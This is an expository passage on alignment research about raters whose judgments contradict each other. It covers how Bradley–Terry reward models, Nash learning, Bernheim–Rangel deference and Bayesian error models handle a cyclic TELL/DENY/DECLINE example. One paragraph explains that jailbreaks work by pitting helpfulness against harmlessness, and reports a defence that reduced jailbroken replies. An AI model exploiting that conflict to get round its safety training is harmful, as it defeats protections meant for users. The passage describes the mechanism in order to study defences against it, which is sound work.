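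The count also depends on which other replies are in the data. If the developers add a fourth reply, OVERSHARE, which reveals the colleague's medication as well as the epilepsy, the tie can break. Say the rater always prefers TELL to OVERSHARE, and otherwise treats OVERSHARE like TELL, choosing DECLINE over it eight times in ten and DENY over it once in ten. TELL then has 21 wins out of 30 and DECLINE has 19. Adding a worse version of TELL has broken the tie in TELL's favour, although the rater's choices among the original three replies have not changed.

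*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends the comparison with voting by matching common training objectives to voting rules. It points out that Borda-like rules can fail to choose an option that a majority prefers to each alternative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a related 2024 result by Ge and colleagues. When the score is a weighted sum of a reply's features, the Bradley–Terry fit can rank one reply above another even when every rater prefers the other. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes models that drop the single score and predict each pairwise preference directly, which lets them represent cycles.

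An example from Xing shows that the fit can go wrong without any contradiction. Suppose raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. Every majority agrees with the ranking A, B, C. But B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, so the reward model ranks B first. A reversed majority therefore does not prove that the raters' preferences were cyclic.

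Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. In this model, the log odds of a choice are

η + β × Δ

where Δ is how much better one reply is after full reflection, β is how much attention the rater gives to the difference, and η is a default tendency, for example towards a familiar format. In the example, A is better than B by as much as B is better than C, but the difference between B and C is five times easier to see. The comparisons reveal only the total, so a 50–50 split may mean that two replies are equally good or that raters missed the difference. Xing proves that no amount of such data can separate these possibilities without further assumptions.

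### When the conflicting judgments concern different prompts

So far, the rater has compared all three pairs for one prompt. If one comparison had been missing, the data would have contained no cycle and the reward model would have fitted it perfectly.

| Missing pair | Ranking the model learns | Its prediction for the missing pair | What the rater would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DENY or DECLINE | DECLINE, TELL, DENY | DECLINE, 97% | DENY, 70% |
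| DECLINE or TELL | TELL, DENY, DECLINE | TELL, 95% | DECLINE, 80% |
| TELL or DENY | DENY, DECLINE, TELL | DENY, 90% | TELL, 90% |

Each version of the model is confident about the missing pair, and each is wrong. Nothing in the remaining comparisons would warn the developers.

The conflict is even harder to notice when the judgments concern different prompts. Raters normally compare two replies to the same prompt, so training constrains only the score differences within each prompt. If a model could set its scores separately for every prompt, judgments about different prompts would never conflict. But developers need a reward model that generalises by applying what it learned from some prompts to others, so these judgments can conflict.

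Suppose a simple reward model subtracts one penalty for a falsehood, a second for disclosing a secret and a third for leaving a question unanswered. The training data contains no direct questions about secrets. The rater chooses a true reply over a false one 95% of the time on factual questions, a discreet reply over one that volunteers someone's secret 90% of the time, and an answer over a refusal 80% of the time on ordinary questions. The penalties that fit these rates exactly are ln 19, ln 9 and ln 4, or about 2.94, 2.20 and 1.39, and no judgment in the data conflicts with any other.

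Then a user asks about the colleague. DENY scores −2.94, TELL −2.20 and DECLINE −1.39, so the model ranks DECLINE first. With τ = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained assistant would decline more than 99.9% of the time. The rater may well approve, but has never said whether keeping a secret matters more than answering a question. The penalties only measure how reliably the rater avoided each fault when nothing else was at stake. If the refusals in the training data had been more blatant, the rater might have rejected them 99% of the time, which would have raised the penalty for refusing to 4.60 and made the model rank TELL first.

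In one part of a well-known dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful and honest reply, and in the other they chose replies that did not go along with harmful requests. Developers often train one reward model on both parts. Most prompts involve only one of these two aims, but many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around an assistant's safety training) work by making the two aims conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this dataset to test distributional preference learning, in which the model estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. The range widened where the aims conflicted. When the researchers penalised replies with a wide range, the reward model favoured jailbroken replies much less often.

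In that dataset, the developers had chosen both aims and knew which instruction applied to each comparison. The invented rater's rules have no such labels. The developers could see from a wide range of scores for TELL that something is unsettled, but they would still have to find the judgments responsible and decide what to do about them.

Whether a conflict shows up also depends on which replies the model can tell apart. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different replies as the same, and the other from preferences that no single score can represent. Under mild assumptions, a more detailed internal representation reduces the first part but raises the lower limit they derive for the second, because the model now distinguishes replies whose comparisons form cycles. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, the total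 error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

In the colleague case, a crude model might distinguish replies only by whether they reveal the secret. It would treat DENY and DECLINE as the same reply, so the cycle would not appear. The disclosing reply won 11 of 20 comparisons, so the model would predict that the rater slightly favours disclosing confidences.

### Finding cycles

Cycles in a set of comparisons are easy to find. One method draws an arrow from each preferred reply to the reply it beat, then repeatedly removes any reply that no arrow points to, along with its arrows. If some replies can't be removed, there is a cycle among them. In the invented rater's data, no reply can be removed even at the first step, because every reply has an arrow pointing to it. The work grows in proportion to the number of replies and arrows, so the method is practical even for very large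 datasets. It is much harder to check whether general rules are consistent.

If raters have compared every pair and there are no ties, checking groups of three is enough to tell whether the judgments contain a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. In practice most pairs have not been compared, so a cycle of four may contain no three items that were all compared with each other, and checking groups of three would miss it.

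It is harder to tell whether a cycle reflects anything more than chance. Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two AI models. The full dataset had 57,477 votes on 64 models. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The votes on each pair give the log odds that one model beats the other. Any set of such log odds splits into a part that some set of scores could produce and a cyclic part that no scores could. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log odds. In simulated votes with no true cycles, it averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in fewer than one simulation in a hundred.

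No single set of scores fits the Arena votes exactly, but the misfit is small. The test shows that the votes have some cyclic structure, though no individual group of three models stood out. Because the votes come from many people and prompts, the test doesn't show whose judgments conflict. For the invented rater, the same calculation gives a cyclic part of about 88%.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) presents a statistical model that estimates a ranking and a cyclic component together. This helps developers locate cycles, but it doesn't give them a neutral way to discard the cycles. Subtracting the cyclic part from the invented rater's log odds puts TELL 0.09 ahead of DECLINE, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives a tie.

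### Paired questions and separate criteria

Other tests ask a second question whose answer should follow from the first. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, applied three of them to AI models acting as judges:

- Transitivity: do the judge's comparisons among several items contain a cycle?
- Order: does the judge give the same answer when the two items swap places?
- Negation: does the judge reverse its answer when the question asks which item is worse?

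When models compared summaries, their judgments were free of cycles in 82.5% to 96.2% of groups of five items, depending on the model. Random answers would be free of cycles in about 12% of groups. But a model could do well on one test and badly on another. Mistral-7B had no cycles in 95.1% of groups but correctly reversed its answer for only 51.2% of negated questions. Asking models to reason step by step before answering often made their judgments less transitive, perhaps because the reasoning introduced a different standard for each comparison. These models are long out of date, but the tests work equally well for newer models and for people.

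The invented rater would probably pass the negation test as well as the order test, since someone who finds TELL better than DENY because TELL is true will also call DENY the worse reply. Only the transitivity test would detect the problem, and only if the developers had collected judgments on all three pairs.

Another way to find contradictions is to ask raters for scores on separate criteria as well as an overall verdict. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference where reviewers scored each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation and also gave an overall rating. Kitch and Shah estimated how reviewers as a group turn the three scores into a rating, assuming only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the rating. They then looked for reviews whose rating differed from the one this estimate gave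 for the reviewer's own scores. In a simplified model of the conference's decisions, correcting these differences would change nearly 16% of the decisions.

This compares each reviewer with the group, so it also flags reviewers who are consistent but have unusual priorities. To find contradictions within one reviewer's judgments, developers would have to compare the priorities that the reviewer's verdicts imply. TELL and DENY both answer the question, so choosing TELL over DENY puts honesty above secrecy. Choosing DECLINE over TELL puts secrecy above answering, and choosing DENY over DECLINE puts answering above honesty, so the three priorities form a cycle.

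Criterion scores could therefore also reveal conflicts between a rater's judgments on different prompts. A rater might put honesty above secrecy in one conversation, secrecy above answering in another and answering above honesty in a third, without any reply appearing twice. This would be a contradiction only if the rater's priorities were supposed to stay the same across conversations, and a rater could reasonably protect a medical secret more strictly than plans for a surprise party.

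### Filtering out inconsistent raters

A simpler policy is to remove raters who seem unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues examined its effects on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three models agreed. For each rater who had scored at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated

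variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance in random sets of the same size from the rater's own scores

A ratio far below 1 means the rater treats prompts on the same theme alike. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much the scores vary.

Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than the other raters' scores. Filtering out the raters with high ratios changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small projects by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and draws from the less consistent half changed it on 11. They could not use demographic or psychological traits to predict which raters would be inconsistent, and they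 leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

The numbers show that filtering makes the data stricter about harm, but the ratio doesn't measure logical conflict. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity, so a rater who notices the differences will give more varied scores than one who reacts only to the theme. A rater who applies J1, J2 and J3 without exception could get a low ratio and stay in the data, along with the hidden contradiction between those rules. Another rater who noticed that the rules clash and started to judge case by case could get a higher ratio and be removed.

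Filtering also cannot distinguish a contradiction from the absence of an opinion. Two raters might each compare TELL with DECLINE a hundred times and choose each reply fifty times. One has no view and clicks at random. The other is strongly committed to both secrecy and answering questions, and chooses according to whichever comes to mind. A filter treats them the same because their data looks the same. But the first rater's choices contain nothing to learn, while the second rater might settle the matter if someone pointed out that the two commitments conflict.

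Ghafouri and colleagues had to look beyond the scores to sort inconsistent ratings by cause. They took 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which one person had given different scores to an identical exchange, and judged whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about its content. They classified 25 cases as having no opinion behind them, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, four as apparent misunderstandings of the task, and one as a real but unsettled view. None of these categories describes firm commitments that conflict. The second rater's choices would most likely count as opinions formed on the spot, but the recommended remedy for those, a better-designed question, would not resolve the conflict.

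Response times might provide some of the missing information. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time gave a little information about the size of the difference, and a single choice gave almost none. A rater torn between two values may also hesitate longer than one clicking at random, but this experiment cannot show that, because judging angles is too different from judging replies.

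### Contradictions that need a missing premise

J1, J2 and J3 conflict only when someone asks the assistant directly about something it knows in confidence. If no prompt in the data includes such a case, the rater can pass every test of repetition, order, negation and transitivity, so someone has to invent the case to find the contradiction.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched on a large scale for contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They then had language models write user requests that bring the two values in each pair into conflict. One request asks for a paragraph promising a company's board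 that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

The researchers gave more than 300,000 requests to twelve leading models of the time and scored how far each reply favoured either value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. To see whether this pointed to flaws in the rules, the researchers had three AI judges check replies from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. The judges found fault with all five replies to 9.7% of the requests on which the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they largely agreed.

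Some of these failures came from principles that clash. The specification required models to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid helping with harm. For certain requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses, answering broke the second principle and refusing broke the first. Other failures came from vague wording, and the judges agreed only moderately about which responses complied. High disagreement is therefore a reason to examine a request more closely, but it does not prove that the rules contradict each other. *Mind the Gap* (2026) observes that until someone resolves the conflicts between principles, annotators and training algorithms have to choose which principle to follow.

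Developers could use the same method on a rater's rules, but testing two at a time might miss the colleague case, because a reply can satisfy any two of the three rules and the contradiction appears only when a scenario involves all three. The list of 3,307 values contains about six billion groups of three, compared with about 5.5 million pairs, and the researchers sampled fewer than 3% of the pairs.

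## Keeping the judgments as stated

Developers who discover that a rater's judgments conflict can defer to the rater and train on the judgments as they are. This is often just the easiest option, but there is also a principled argument for it.

### The argument for deference

The argument has three premises:

- The stated judgments are the only thing the rater has authorised.
- Logic shows that at least one of the conflicting judgments has to go, but not which one.
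- Anyone else who picks the one to go substitutes their own values for the rater's.

If all this is right, developers should not correct the judgments even when they can prove that they conflict.

Economists have defended a similar view of authorisation, because consumers' choices conflict too. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish two reasons for respecting people's choices. One is that choices reveal people's true objectives. The other, which they adopt, is that choices can guide us "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". On this view, the rater's choice of TELL over DENY counts regardless of why the rater made it, so nobody has to guess at hidden objectives.

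But the rater has authorised less than the developers need. The rater said which of two replies was better, but never approved a policy for all three. The rater also stated J1, J2 and J3, which no reply can satisfy together, so in the colleague case the developers can defer to the comparisons but not to all the rules. The rater's authority also doesn't guarantee that the judgments express what the rater cares about. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most of them never define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in. The premise is therefore a good reason not to invent judgments for the rater, but a weaker reason to think the existing ones are enough.

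The claim about logic holds up better. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, illustrate it with a conflict that Leonard Savage found in his own preferences. Savage considered two choices:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
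| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

He preferred A in the first choice and B in the second. The second choice is the same as the first, except that in both options an 89% chance of $500,000 has become an 89% chance of nothing. Under Savage's axioms, a change common to both options should not matter, so he had to pick A twice, pick B twice, or give up an axiom. The axioms do not favour A or B. Savage wrote that people must settle such cases by reflection, and that "deduction will typically be of little relevance".

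Where logic doesn't settle the matter, developers could use the counts and drop the smallest majority in the rater's data, which is the seven in ten for DENY over DECLINE. DECLINE would then be the best reply. But the counts measure how reliably the rater made each choice, not how much the rater cares about honesty, secrecy or answering questions, so the developers would be making a further assumption by dropping the smallest majority.

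The premise about substituted values counts against silent corrections, but leaving the conflict in the data also has consequences that the rater didn't choose. The developers chose the Bradley–Terry formula, and training on its scores made the assistant disclose the colleague's epilepsy about half the time. The premise also applies only to corrections made by other people, so it gives no reason for leaving the judgments as stated rather than asking the rater.

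The method determines how much developers can defer to raters without adding their own values. Two methods are exact enough to test on the rater's data.

### A mix of replies that no other reply beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the reward model with a preference model. A preference model takes two replies at once and predicts how often people would choose one over the other, so it can represent the rater's 90%, 80% and 70% unchanged.

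The developers then look for the system that does best against its strongest opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

Here π and π′ are two versions of the system, each with its own probabilities for the possible replies. P is the probability that the rater would choose a reply drawn from π over one drawn from π′. When both versions solve this problem, neither can gain by changing its probabilities, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

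In the colleague case, let t, d and c be the probabilities of TELL, DENY and DECLINE. No reply can win more than half of its comparisons with the mix, or a rival could beat the mix by always giving that reply. Since the mix ties with itself, every reply it uses must win exactly half. TELL's win rate is 40 percentage points above half against DENY and 30 points below half against DECLINE, so it wins exactly half overall when 0.4d = 0.3c. The same reasoning gives 0.2c = 0.4t for DENY and 0.3t = 0.2d for DECLINE, so t : d : c = 2 : 3 : 4.

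| Reply | Comparison between the other two | Margin over an even split | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TELL | DENY over DECLINE, 70% | 20 points | 2/9 (22%) |
| DENY | DECLINE over TELL, 80% | 30 points | 3/9 (33%) |
| DECLINE | TELL over DENY, 90% | 40 points | 4/9 (44%) |

So the system lies in a third of cases, although the rater preferred the truth to this lie nine times in ten. DENY stays in the mix because it beats DECLINE, which in turn beats TELL. As the table shows, each reply's share depends on the comparison between the other two. Even if the rater had chosen TELL over DENY every time, the system would still lie 30% of the time, and it would tell the truth less often, 20% of the time instead of 22%. DECLINE's share would increase by the amount the other two lost.

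The mix does have advantages over the Bradley–Terry scores. The assistant trained on those scores gives TELL and DECLINE about equally often, and a system that always declined would beat it in 65% of comparisons. That system would lose to DENY 70% of the time. Nothing beats the 2 : 3 : 4 mix more than half the time. The mix also stays the same when OVERSHARE is added. OVERSHARE, the worse version of TELL that broke the tie between TELL and DECLINE in the Bradley–Terry fit, would win only 39% of its comparisons with the mix, so it gets no share.

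*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) identifies the same solution with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. If one option beats every other by a majority, the rule always picks it, and otherwise it can spread the probability over several options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes replies exactly when no reply beats all the others. A cycle alone doesn't force a mix, because if the developers found a fourth reply that the rater preferred to each of the three in the cycle, even by 51% to 49%, the system would always give that one. With only those three replies, each gets some of the probability, so the system will sometimes lie.

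Munos and colleagues defend mixing as a way to respect diverse preferences. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size favour different replies. A slight change in the groups' sizes makes the reward-trained system switch entirely from one reply to another, while the equilibrium shares change only gradually. Giving each group's favourite about a third of the time is a reasonable compromise between people. But the invented rater is one person, who was never asked to compare lotteries. Mixing also has effects that comparisons of single replies can't show. For example, a user who asks about the colleague in five separate conversations would have a 72% chance of hearing the secret at least once.

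The shares can also jump when a preference rate changes slightly. If the rater's true rate for DENY over DECLINE were 51%, the system would lie 42% of the time. At 49%, DECLINE would beat both other replies and the system would never lie. Ten comparisons cannot distinguish these rates. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call this problem "fragile consensus". Their remedy is to train the system against an opponent that can choose the least favourable preference rates within a set distance of the estimates. In their summarisation tests, AI judges preferred the resulting summaries to those from ordinary Nash learning in five of six configurations. Developers still have to decide how far from the estimates the opponent can go.

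They also have to decide what a win is worth. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study games whose payoff is some function of the win rate. They ask when the equilibrium stays within the Smith set, the smallest group of replies whose members all beat every reply outside it. For continuous payoffs, there are two conditions:

- A win rate below one half pays less than an even split.
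- The payoffs for win rates of t and 1 − t average to the payoff for an even split.

Many payoffs qualify. In the colleague case, the Smith set contains all three replies, so the guarantee doesn't rule any of them out. With log odds as the payoff, TELL, DENY and DECLINE get shares of 19%, 31% and 50%. If the payoff counts only which reply wins each majority, each gets a third. The rater's judgments are the same in both cases, so the differences come from the developers' choice of payoff. Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth, learnable payoff can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target mix.

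Finding the equilibrium takes some care, because a system that keeps adapting to its latest opponent can circle around it. The algorithm of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. Blend the current system with the starting system.
2. Estimate how often each reply would beat a reply from the blend.
3. Starting from the blend, raise the probability of replies that win often.

With a penalty τ on drift from the starting system, the algorithm provably approaches a unique equilibrium. If the three replies start out equally likely and τ = 0.1, that equilibrium is about 27% TELL, 28% DENY and 45% DECLINE. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) proves that another algorithm reaches the original equilibrium without the penalty if some equilibrium uses every reply, as one does here. Still, a system learns only about the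 replies it tries. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the performance lost by exploring too little can grow exponentially as τ shrinks, and proposes a method that avoids this.

In the original summarisation experiment, a large AI judge preferred one Nash-MD system to the RLHF baseline about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues warn that this does not show Nash-MD is better, since the two systems relied on different learned models. The comparison also offers little insight into contradictions, because a better summary is not evidence that a rater wants a mix of telling, lying and declining.

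### Preferences that no choice contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel's method keeps fewer of the judgments and does not use lotteries. Their "unambiguous choice relation" keeps "x is better than y" only if the person never chooses y from any set of options that also contains x, so a choice among three replies can cancel a preference between two.

Suppose the developers treat the majority pick in each pair as the rater's choice, then show all three replies together, and the rater picks DECLINE. "DENY is better than DECLINE" no longer qualifies, because the rater has now chosen DECLINE when DENY was available. The opposite doesn't qualify either, because the rater chose DENY when only those two were on offer. The other two preferences still qualify, but the preferences no longer form a cycle. DECLINE is the only one of the three that no other reply unambiguously beats.

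Any other pick would also have broken the cycle:

| Pick from all three | Preference that drops out | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| DECLINE | DENY over DECLINE | DECLINE |
| TELL | DECLINE over TELL | TELL |
| DENY | TELL over DENY | DENY |

Bernheim and Rangel prove that this always works if people choose something from every finite set of options. Suppose the unambiguous relation had a cycle and a person chose from all the options in it. Their choice would be unambiguously worse than another option in the cycle, but people never choose an unambiguously worse option when the better one is available. So there can be no cycle. The proof depends on the choice from the full set. With only pairwise choices, which reward models usually learn from, the relation can still be cyclic.

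This form of deference addresses the worry about substituted values better than Nash learning does, because the rater's own choice determines which preference drops out. Bernheim and Rangel also show that, of all the relations under which a chosen option is never improvable, theirs ranks the most pairs. But the developers still make two decisions. If they read "never" literally, the single choice of DENY over TELL leaves that pair unranked. The other pairs would go unranked for the same reason, so all three replies would be acceptable. Counting only majority choices avoids this but ignores the minority choices.

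The developers make the other decision when they turn the relation into scores. The relation ranks DECLINE above TELL and TELL above DENY, but leaves DECLINE and DENY unranked. Scores that follow those rankings must also put DECLINE above DENY. If DECLINE and DENY were the only possible replies, the scores would favour DECLINE, although the rater picked DENY over DECLINE seven times in ten.

Developers could ask the rater which of the conflicting choices to keep, but Bernheim and Rangel regard the answer as one more choice, made in its own circumstances. Adding it to the data can create new conflicts, and giving it priority over the earlier choices requires a justification from outside the choices themselves. The one reason they accept for discarding a choice is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. For example, suppose someone picks x when they hear the options described, and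 y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, we should trust the choice of x.

Their examples of misunderstanding include considering only some of the options and wrongly predicting the consequences of a choice. Missing an inference might also count as misunderstanding in this sense. Developers could then discard some of the judgments as mistakes, and would be starting to correct raters rather than defer to them.

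### Whether there is a consistent rater underneath

Infante and colleagues criticise the wider programme of correcting people's choices in this way, which they call preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Its supporters treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes every person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in an error-prone psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

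In one of their examples, an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had just received a mug asked a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It is hard to see how the wording could justify such a difference, but we cannot tell from this which price is mistaken.

They also imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe, but with flawless reasoning, memory and self-control. If nothing in Joe's values settles whether cake is better than fruit, SuperReasoner can also choose by display without making an error. Removing Joe's errors therefore need not reveal a hidden preference.

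A SuperReasoner version of the invented rater would see at once that J1, J2 and J3 conflict and would have to give up at least one, whereas Joe in the cafeteria has not accepted any statements that contradict each other. But even with perfect reasoning, the rater might not know which rule to give up. The critique therefore counts against developers who claim to know which repair the rater "really" wants, but not against the finding that the rules conflict. It also leaves room for correcting plain errors. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake, and a rater who misreads a reply is in much the same position.

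Hausman replied to the critique, and in *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On this view, purified preferences can be a coherent standard for judging a person's choices even if no inner agent produces them. This defence avoids the doubtful psychology, but in the colleague case it still leaves at least three coherent standards, one for each rule the rater might give up.

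*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes the underlying choice as between two principles. One requires the preferences used to judge a person's welfare to be the same in every context. The other, consumer sovereignty, gives authority to the person's own choices. The two principles conflict for the invented rater because no single ranking agrees with all three majorities.

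### The money pump

A traditional objection to cyclic preferences is that other people can exploit them to take your money. Suppose the rater owned the right to decide the assistant's reply and had set it to TELL. A trader offers to change it to DECLINE, then to DENY, and then back to TELL, charging £1 each time. A rater who acts on the majority preferences accepts each offer and ends up back at TELL, £3 poorer. At the rates in the example, the rater would accept all three offers about half the time (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504).

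The money-pump objection has little force against raters, because they are paid to judge replies and nobody sells them changes to the assistant. Someone who saw the series of offers coming could also refuse the first. Even a successful money pump shows only that a person who acts on all three preferences together will lose money. It doesn't show which preference is wrong, so developers can't use it to decide which one to correct.

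The rater's cyclic preferences put the developers at more risk than the rater. Suppose the developers test one change at a time and adopt whichever reply the rater prefers. They replace TELL with DECLINE, then DECLINE with DENY, then DENY with TELL. At ten comparisons per test, they have used thirty comparisons to return to the original reply, even though each change counted as an improvement.

Neither exact form of deference has this problem. Bernheim and Rangel prove that nobody can money-pump a planner who follows their relation. With the Nash mix, the rater would prefer any proposed replacement only half the time, so the developers should not pay for any change. The money pump is therefore an objection to following pairwise judgments one after another, and developers can avoid it without deciding which of the rater's values is mistaken.

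## Inferring preferences through a model of the rater's errors

Bernheim and Rangel let developers discard a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. A more ambitious approach is to treat every judgment as a possible mistake. The developers describe how a rater makes mistakes, then use that description to infer the preference that probably produced the judgments.

### Working backwards from judgments

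The method has three steps:

1. List the preferences the rater might have, and decide how probable each one is before looking at the data.
2. For each preference, calculate how likely a fallible person who held it would be to make the judgments in the data.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each preference, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

This is Bayes' rule:

P(preference | judgments) ∝ P(judgments | preference) × P(preference)

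Suppose the invented rater compares each pair of replies once and chooses TELL over DENY, DECLINE over TELL, and DENY over DECLINE. The developers assume that the rater has a consistent ranking of the three replies, that all six possible rankings are equally likely at the start, and that each comparison independently has a 10% chance of contradicting that ranking.

If the true ranking is DECLINE, TELL, DENY, the rater got two pairs right and one wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Two other rankings also require a single error. The remaining three require two errors, and each has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The six probabilities add up to 0.27, so each single-error ranking gets 0.081/0.27, or 30%, and the developers can't tell from the data which judgment was wrong.

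But they may have reason to think that one comparison is harder than the others. TELL and DENY contradict each other, which prompts a rater who sees them together to check which is true. Nothing in DECLINE contradicts DENY, so a rater who sees those two has to recall the colleague's condition and infer that the denial is false. Suppose this raises the error rate for that pair to 30%. The ranking DECLINE, TELL, DENY now has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243 out of a new total of 0.43, or about 57%.

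| Ranking, best first | Judgments that would be errors | All error rates 10% | DENY over DECLINE 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECLINE, TELL, DENY | DENY over DECLINE | 30% | 57% |
| TELL, DENY, DECLINE | DECLINE over TELL | 30% | 15% |
| DENY, DECLINE, TELL | TELL over DENY | 30% | 15% |
| TELL, DECLINE, DENY | DECLINE over TELL, DENY over DECLINE | 3% | 6% |
| DECLINE, DENY, TELL | TELL over DENY, DENY over DECLINE | 3% | 6% |
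| DENY, TELL, DECLINE | TELL over DENY, DECLINE over TELL | 3% | 2% |

The rater's answers are the same in both columns. Only the developers' assumption about the rater's reasoning has changed.

### Noisy rationality

The most common error model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of choosing an option x proportional to the exponential of β times its utility U:

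P(x) ∝ e^(βU(x))

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably. With two options, this model is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores r = βU. Ordinary reward modelling therefore already infers preferences through a very simple error model.

Under this formula, raters often err when two options are close in value, but they are never more likely to choose the worse option than the better one. A rater who fails to notice that DENY is false, however, may fail every time, so most of their choices can be errors. The formula contains only utilities and noise, so developers who use it must either conclude that DENY is better than DECLINE or attribute the repeated choice to chance.

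The fixed error rates in the table have the same weakness when the rater repeats each comparison. With the original thirty choices and an error rate of 10% throughout, each choice that agrees with a ranking makes that ranking nine times as probable, relative to a choice that disagrees. DECLINE, TELL, DENY agrees with 20 of the choices and the next best ranking, TELL, DENY, DECLINE, agrees with 18, so the first is 81 times as probable as the second and has a probability of almost 99%. But if the first ranking is correct, the rater got DENY and DECLINE the wrong way round seven times in ten, which independent slips at a rate of 10% would produce only about nine times in a million. The developers would be nearly certain of this ranking even though their own data contradicts the main assumption behind it.

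Adjusting β helps only partly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a common refinement gives each rater a separate β that stays the same in every context. This can't represent a rater who is reliable on one pair and unreliable on another. Xing lets β vary between comparisons, and shows that if a rater pays half as much attention to a difference, developers need roughly four times as many comparisons to find out which reply is better. Even when β varies, no positive value makes the worse reply the more likely choice. In Xing's model, only the added default tendency can do that.

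### Systematic errors and false beliefs

A model can predict behaviour well and still misidentify what a person values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) show this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* with the example of people who smoke every day while wishing to quit. They built an early alternative to such models that infers a person's preferences together with their false beliefs and a systematic bias.

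The bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward d days away by, for example, 1 + d. Such a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, the preference reverses. Only some people foresee such reversals. In the researchers' grid of streets and restaurants, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth wants the same things but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

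The model calculates how likely each of many hypothetical people would be to take the observed route. These people differ in their utilities, beliefs, discount rates, foresight and level of random noise. Suppose the noodle shop on Beth's longer route is closed. Her detour is evidence that she likes noodles if she probably believed the shop was open, but not if she knew it was closed.

Evans and colleagues then compared the model's conclusions with people's. In one test, someone went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the longer route. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. Of 50 participants who saw the same three trips, 54% (±7 points) drew that conclusion. A model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café trip only as noise.

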